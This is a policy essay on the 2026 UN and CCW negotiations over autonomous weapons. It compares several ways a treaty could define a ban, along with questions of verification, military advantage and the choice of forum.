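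Reactions to the compromise varied with what people had hoped for. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the talks, defended the compromise as a significant step. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the agreed mandate "watered-down".

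The mandate goes a little further than the previous one, because the group used to work on "elements of an instrument" and is now supposed to write the instrument. "Elaborate" can also cover much the same drafting as "negotiate". The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" seems more important than the change of verb, because a text that only explained existing law and recommended good practice would now fully meet the mandate. A state that opposes a ban no longer has to argue that the group should depart from its instructions.

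Stop Killer Robots had meanwhile raised its count to 98 states. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is slightly stronger than Jurist's description of the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Even so, the number is large enough to show that the final wording did not reflect what most governments at the conference wanted.

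### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and its results look very different. Resolutions on autonomous weapons go first to its disarmament committee, where every member state can vote.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, which put it on Russia's side by the end of 2025. Both countries later resisted the Geneva text.

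The resolutions made modest requests. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report on governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York, held in May 2025. The 2025 resolution encouraged the Geneva group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations. None of the resolutions was binding, and voting for more consultations does not commit a government to giving up a weapon. The large majorities are therefore good evidence that states want to discuss the subject, but weaker evidence that they would all sign a ban.

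### What consensus does to the wording

The Geneva text has to be acceptable to even the most reluctant government in the room, whereas in New York 156 votes were enough despite five against. The drafters in Geneva have only a few ways to get that agreement. They can weaken the verb, as they did with "prohibited", "needed" and "should". They can tie a duty to existing law, so that it adds nothing for a state that believes it already complies. They can choose a phrase that governments understand differently, such as "context-appropriate", or leave the sentence out, as they did with the limits on changing mission parameters.

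States that oppose a rule can also use the deadline to their advantage. The supporters had spent three years in the expert group and would have had nothing to take to the Review Conference if it had ended without a report. Russia and the United States could more easily accept having no text, so their threats to withhold agreement were more credible. They had the same advantage in November, when the majority kept making concessions through the night.

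The case for accepting this is that a rule matters most if it applies to the countries that build the weapons. South Korea made this point in September, when it asked for a process that includes all the major states. Consensus within the CCW has produced a prohibition before, in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. But few armed forces depended on those lasers, while several now expect to depend on autonomous drones.

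States that lose patience have two other routes. Panama suggested looking at one of them, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The 66 parties that were ready to negotiate in August would be just enough if all of them supported calling one. The conference would still be expected to adopt its text by consensus, so states could raise the same objections again at that stage.

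The other route is a treaty outside the convention, which Løvold now recommends. Campaigners and sympathetic governments secured such treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Both treaties prohibit the weapons outright, but the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither.

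## Whether a ban on fully autonomous use can be written

Whether a treaty comes out of the CCW or a separate conference, its drafters have to decide exactly what it prohibits. A ban on "fully autonomous use" would not be enough, because a government could keep all its weapons by arguing that a person switches them on. The Red Cross aims to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban all of them, according to an ICRC advocacy paper (2026).

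Drafters can single those weapons out by their type, their effects, their targets, the limits on their missions, or the person who decides. Five systems show how differently these rules would work:

- a ship's defence gun, which finds incoming missiles with its own radar and fires at them while the crew watches;
- a Harpy without an abort link;
- an anti-vehicle mine, which waits months or years for something heavy or metallic to pass (the UN disarmament office's *What are LAWS?* counts such mines among the existing weapons with autonomous functions);
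- a drone whose operator has picked out a tank, and whose software completes the attack after jamming cuts the link;
- a program like Lavender or Maven, which proposes targets for officers to approve quickly.

### Banning a type of weapon

Eleven states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a ban on fully autonomous use in *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). The proposal had fourteen sponsors by 2023, according to UNODA. The draft defines meaningful human control as enough human judgement and intervention to keep people responsible, together with the ability to supervise a weapon and abort its operation. It bans autonomous weapons if their autonomous functions are meant for attacks "outside meaningful human control" and their use also fails to comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience.

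The word "and" between the conditions greatly weakens the ban, because the ban then doesn't cover a weapon that nobody controls if its use complies with the law. With "or", lack of control would be enough to ban the weapon.

But the second condition covers any weapon that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants, and combatants who are out of the fight because of wounds, capture or surrender. A Harpy's seeker recognises radar signals and cannot distinguish between people, so on a literal reading the Harpy meets both conditions, as does the mine. A government that wanted to keep its Harpies would answer that a weapon for attacking radars only has to recognise radars.

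A separate clause of the 2022 draft may restrict states more than the ban does. It requires them to retain meaningful human control over any weapon with autonomous functions, "including by remote or controlled deactivation", and sets no second condition.

The sponsors also explained the proposal in different ways. In March 2023 the Philippines (2023) told the Geneva talks that it essentially meant banning weapons that are not predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, or that cannot operate within a responsible chain of command, including those that work through "machine learning and evolution". A Harpy with a fixed list of radar signals might well be acceptable under that explanation, but it fails the draft's definition because nobody can abort it. The jammed drone might be unacceptable under the Philippines' explanation if its software learned to recognise tanks from examples, even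 though a person chose the tank.

### Banning effects that nobody can anticipate

In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph of the draft report that prohibits using autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The United States and five allies had proposed a similar rule in their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which would allow states to develop such weapons only if their effects are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" as distinction and proportionality require.

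This is the only one of the five approaches that both the Red Cross and the United States have supported in writing, so it is the most likely to survive a negotiation by consensus. It also accounts for how risk varies by location. A ship's gun has predictable effects on the open sea but may not in a harbour with light aircraft overhead. The disadvantage is that the commander who wants to launch the weapon also judges whether its effects are predictable enough.

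### Banning weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to add a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It argues that these weapons endanger soldiers who surrender, and that police forces might adopt them even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

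The wording closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". That treaty expressly exempts anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when someone tries to remove the mine, but the Red Cross text does not. A new treaty that used the Red Cross wording and covered mines would therefore ban some that the 1997 treaty left lawful. Drafters and campaigners have already disagreed about whether to include mines. Article 36 (2024) pointed out that a July 2024 draft excluded them even though they fitted its definition of an autonomous weapon.

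This rule permits the jammed drone to attack the tank. The result would be less clear if the operator had picked out a soldier, because a person would have made the choice but the software would be following a human figure. One extra sentence in the rule could settle this. Lavender would remain lawful even though its list was made up of people, because it is not a weapon and an officer approved each target.

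The ICRC also proposes to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The expert group's earlier drafts included this limit, but the 2026 draft report dropped it. The limit would protect civilian vehicles that soldiers use only briefly. Its military drawback is that a drone could no longer search for and attack by itself the ordinary vans and pickup trucks that soldiers often travel in.

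### Capping time, area and number of attacks

The expert group's rolling text of December 2025 lists limits on duration, area and number of engagements but gives no figures. Under the American-led draft, states would consider measures that "control, limit, or otherwise affect" duration, area and scale. Read literally, that wording also covers measures that allow longer flights.

A cap on time makes sense because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles stop beside a radar at random times, on average once every T hours. The chance that at least one does so within t hours is

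1 − e^(−t/T)

If T, the average time between civilian vehicles stopping at a site, is five hours, the chance of meeting one is about 10 percent during a half-hour flight and 70 percent during a six-hour flight. At a remote site where a vehicle stops only once a month, the chance is under 1 percent even for six hours. A single worldwide time limit would therefore be too loose near a town or needlessly strict in a desert. A mine that stays active for a year is almost certain to meet a civilian vehicle at either site.

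A rule that limits how long a weapon can search also needs to limit the area it can search. A munition that flies at 150 kilometres an hour and detects radars up to 10 kilometres on either side searches 1,500 square kilometres in half an hour.

Caps suit the ship's gun poorly because a crew may leave it on automatic for days and the gun has to engage every approaching missile. Drafters could set different caps for different types of target in an annex. *Draft Protocol VI* already allows for a technical annex that the parties can update.

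### Requiring a named person's decision

None of these proposals requires a named person to approve each target. The closest any comes is a clause in the American-led draft that prohibits designing weapons to conduct engagements "that would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators". This adds little, because the law assigns responsibility and an engineer cannot design it into or out of a weapon.

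A stricter rule would require a named person to approve each target before the attack. It would rule out the Harpy, but also the ship's gun in automatic mode. A missile detected 20 kilometres away and flying at twice the speed of sound arrives in about 30 seconds. If six arrive together, an officer has five seconds to approve each target.

This is also the only one of the five rules that could cover targeting software, but the officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would comply with it. The rule would also have to require independent information about the target, enough time to consider it, and a record of both.

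### How the rules compare

The last column of the table lists weapons that a rule would forbid even though the campaign for a treaty has mainly been about others. One such rule, in the fourth row, sets caps of one hour, ten square kilometres and one engagement.

| Rule | Forbids | Leaves lawful | Forbids by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a type of weapon, 2022 wording | The Harpy, on a literal reading | The ship's gun; targeting software | Anti-vehicle mines; perhaps the jammed drone, since nobody can abort it |
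| Ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | The Harpy over an area the commander knows little about; mines where civilian traffic is unpredictable | The ship's gun at sea; the jammed drone if it keeps to the chosen tank; targeting software | Little, because the rule depends on the circumstances |
| Ban on targeting people | None of the five as described | The ship's gun; the Harpy; the jammed drone; targeting software | Anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices |
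| Caps on time, area and engagements | The Harpy on a long search | The jammed drone; targeting software | The ship's gun; almost all mines |
| A named person approves each target | The Harpy | The jammed drone; targeting software whose proposals an officer approves | The ship's gun in automatic mode; anti-vehicle mines |

The ban on targeting people would stop weapons that armies could build in large numbers, such as small drones that search for infantry. It is also the easiest rule for an engineer to follow. It looks weak in the table because none of the five systems targets people. Combining it with caps that vary by type of target would restrict the Harpy without disarming ships. Targeting software needs a separate rule because an operator must approve each of its proposals, so a treaty about weapons that act without an operator cannot sensibly cover it.

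### Vague words and exact ones

Opponents object that nobody can obey a ban whose central term is unclear. Supporters reply that soldiers already apply proportionality, which is also an open-ended standard, though only after decades of training in it.

A better reply is that the ban does not need the phrase "human control". In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC argued that the principle of human control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty "even if 'human control' is not explicitly included as a requirement". The prohibitions could then refer to target profiles and flight times. The ICRC also argues that new rules would give developers clarity and spare them expensive redesigns. This is plausible only if the rules are this concrete.

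Exact rules can be evaded. If the limit is an hour, a manufacturer can build a drone that flies for 59 minutes, and an army can launch one after another. The open standard about effects would still apply to the whole series, which is a good reason to keep it alongside the caps.

### Checking a software setting

Autonomy is harder to inspect than a missile's size or range. Two drones may differ only in a setting that makes one of them wait for approval, and an operator can change that setting after the inspectors leave. Governments are also unlikely to hand over source code, as Türkiye made clear in September 2026.

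The mine ban treaty has had a similar problem with the Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. The treaty permits a Claymore that a soldier fires on command but forbids one that a tripwire sets off, and the same device can work either way. Parties have had to rely largely on each other's reports about how they modify and use their Claymores, and most have accepted this.

Some limits on autonomous weapons would be easier to check. A manufacturer can demonstrate an abort link or a self-destruct timer on a test range without showing anyone the code. After an attack, investigators can recover electronics from the wreckage and compare the time of the strike with records of jamming. *Draft Protocol VI* would have states register and track their autonomous weapons and report each year on compliance. An army that planned to cheat on a large scale would also have to test the forbidden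 mode and train people to use it, which other countries might notice.

None of this would reliably reveal a capability that a government keeps for emergencies. The difficulty of verification is therefore a strong objection to banning the possession or development of such weapons, especially as software that recognises people has many harmless uses. It is a weaker objection to banning their use, because states enforce most of the law of armed conflict by investigating what happened rather than by inspecting arsenals.

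### What an army would give up

The rules differ a lot in how much military advantage an army would lose. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of every 100 drones during the final approach, and all the others reach their targets. If software can guide 80 percent of the jammed drones to the vehicles their operators chose, 88 arrive instead of 40. No army at war will readily give up that software guidance. But a ban on targeting people and a cap on flight time would both allow it, because a person has chosen the vehicle and the software controls only the last few seconds. An army that wanted drones to hunt infantry by themselves would lose much more under the ban on targeting people.

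Military advantage explains much of why the two treaties that campaigners cite most often turned out differently. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. It defines such blindness partly by a score on an eye chart. It does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate military lasers, so armies kept their rangefinders and target designators. It bans use and transfer but not development, and provides for no inspections. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined, giving up a use of lasers that few armies depended on.

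The mine ban treaty required governments to destroy a weapon that many armies used, and its parties destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used these mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Ukraine is a party and announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, though the treaty doesn't provide for suspension or let a state at war complete its withdrawal.

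Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, four of the five states that left, also sponsored the 2024 version of the American-led articles. A clause in the 2023 version would suit them because it accepts the use of autonomous weapons within specific locations "to deny enemy forces access to such locations", which is also the purpose of a minefield.

These withdrawals show that a ban can lose the states that most expect to need the weapon, but they do not show that the ban was useless before those states left. A country that has destroyed its mines needs time and money to replace them, while one that leaves a treaty on autonomous weapons might need only a software update, which would give its neighbours less warning.

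### Whether existing law is enough

The American-led draft ends with an article under which its provisions "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". In a 2024 submission, the United States said states should explain specifically how existing rules apply to these weapons and how to implement those rules.

Some governments hold that existing law is sufficient, and also that autonomous weapons face no inherent prohibition because existing law does not mention them. Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, calls this kind of argument circular. The two claims are consistent, since the law limits the use of most weapons without naming them. But the fact that the law applies does not show that it is sufficient. American military lawyers concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers' eyes was lawful, but states later banned blinding lasers.

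Existing law mostly judges one attack at a time. A commander could conclude in good faith that an autonomous weapon may attack soldiers in a trench with no civilians nearby, but that judgement would no longer be correct if one of the soldiers surrendered. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations. If that is correct, a rule covering all such weapons will prevent more unlawful deaths than leaving commanders to judge each attack separately in a hurry.

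The American-led draft also contains the best argument against a ban, which is that using an autonomous weapon could itself be a feasible precaution. If using such a weapon ever harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives, a ban that applies "in all circumstances" would forbid the safer choice. The Red Cross proposal accepts this drawback for weapons aimed at people. For weapons aimed at military objects, the argument is a good reason to limit their use rather than ban them.

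### What the civilian bans show

Civilian law has banned some automated decisions for decades, with mixed results. Article 22 of the GDPR relied on the vague word "solely", which regulators and courts gradually made usable. Enforcement was slow. The Dutch fine against Uber came in 2026 for practices that ended in 2022, and it depended on drivers who knew they had lost their accounts and could complain, and on an authority with the power to investigate. People killed in an air strike cannot complain, and the army that killed them usually controls the evidence.

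The German rule on discretion in section 35a avoids some of these difficulties. It excludes certain types of decision from full automation, so a court does not have to find out how carefully an official read a file. A ban on targeting people would work similarly, since investigators would need to know what the weapon was set to target, not what its operator was thinking.

A treaty could also copy the European regulators' demand for records by requiring armed forces to record who activated each weapon, for what area and how long, and against which targets. A missing record would itself be a breach. An army could still falsify the record, but it could no longer defend an unexplained strike by saying that somebody must have been in control.

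### Inside the convention or outside it

The forum will probably determine which rule states can adopt. Under the CCW's consensus rule, the ban on unforeseeable effects has the best chance, because the United States has already proposed a version of it. The ban on targeting people would need every party's consent.

A separate conference could adopt both by majority vote. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The CCW has only 128 parties, so some of these supporters have no say in its decisions. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Human Rights Watch (2022) favours negotiating a treaty through a process that is either independent or started by the General Assembly, citing the success of earlier treaties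 made this way. Acheson adds that most disarmament has not come from the governments developing the weapons.

Withdrawals from the mine ban treaty are the main evidence against a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, because they suggest that members that border a heavily armed non-member may leave when they feel threatened. But a CCW protocol that Russia accepts may not restrict anything Russia wants to do. The stronger treaty seems worth having even with fewer members, because it would at least bind the companies and armies of the countries that join, and some of those countries export drones.

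States could also combine the two routes, as they did for the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty at a consensus-based conference. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. If the expert group's draft is also blocked after 2028, its supporters could take it to the General Assembly, and could first add the ban on targeting people. The largest military powers might not join. China abstained in the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty and joined it in 2020, but Russia never joined, and the United States signed that treaty and later announced that it would not ratify it.
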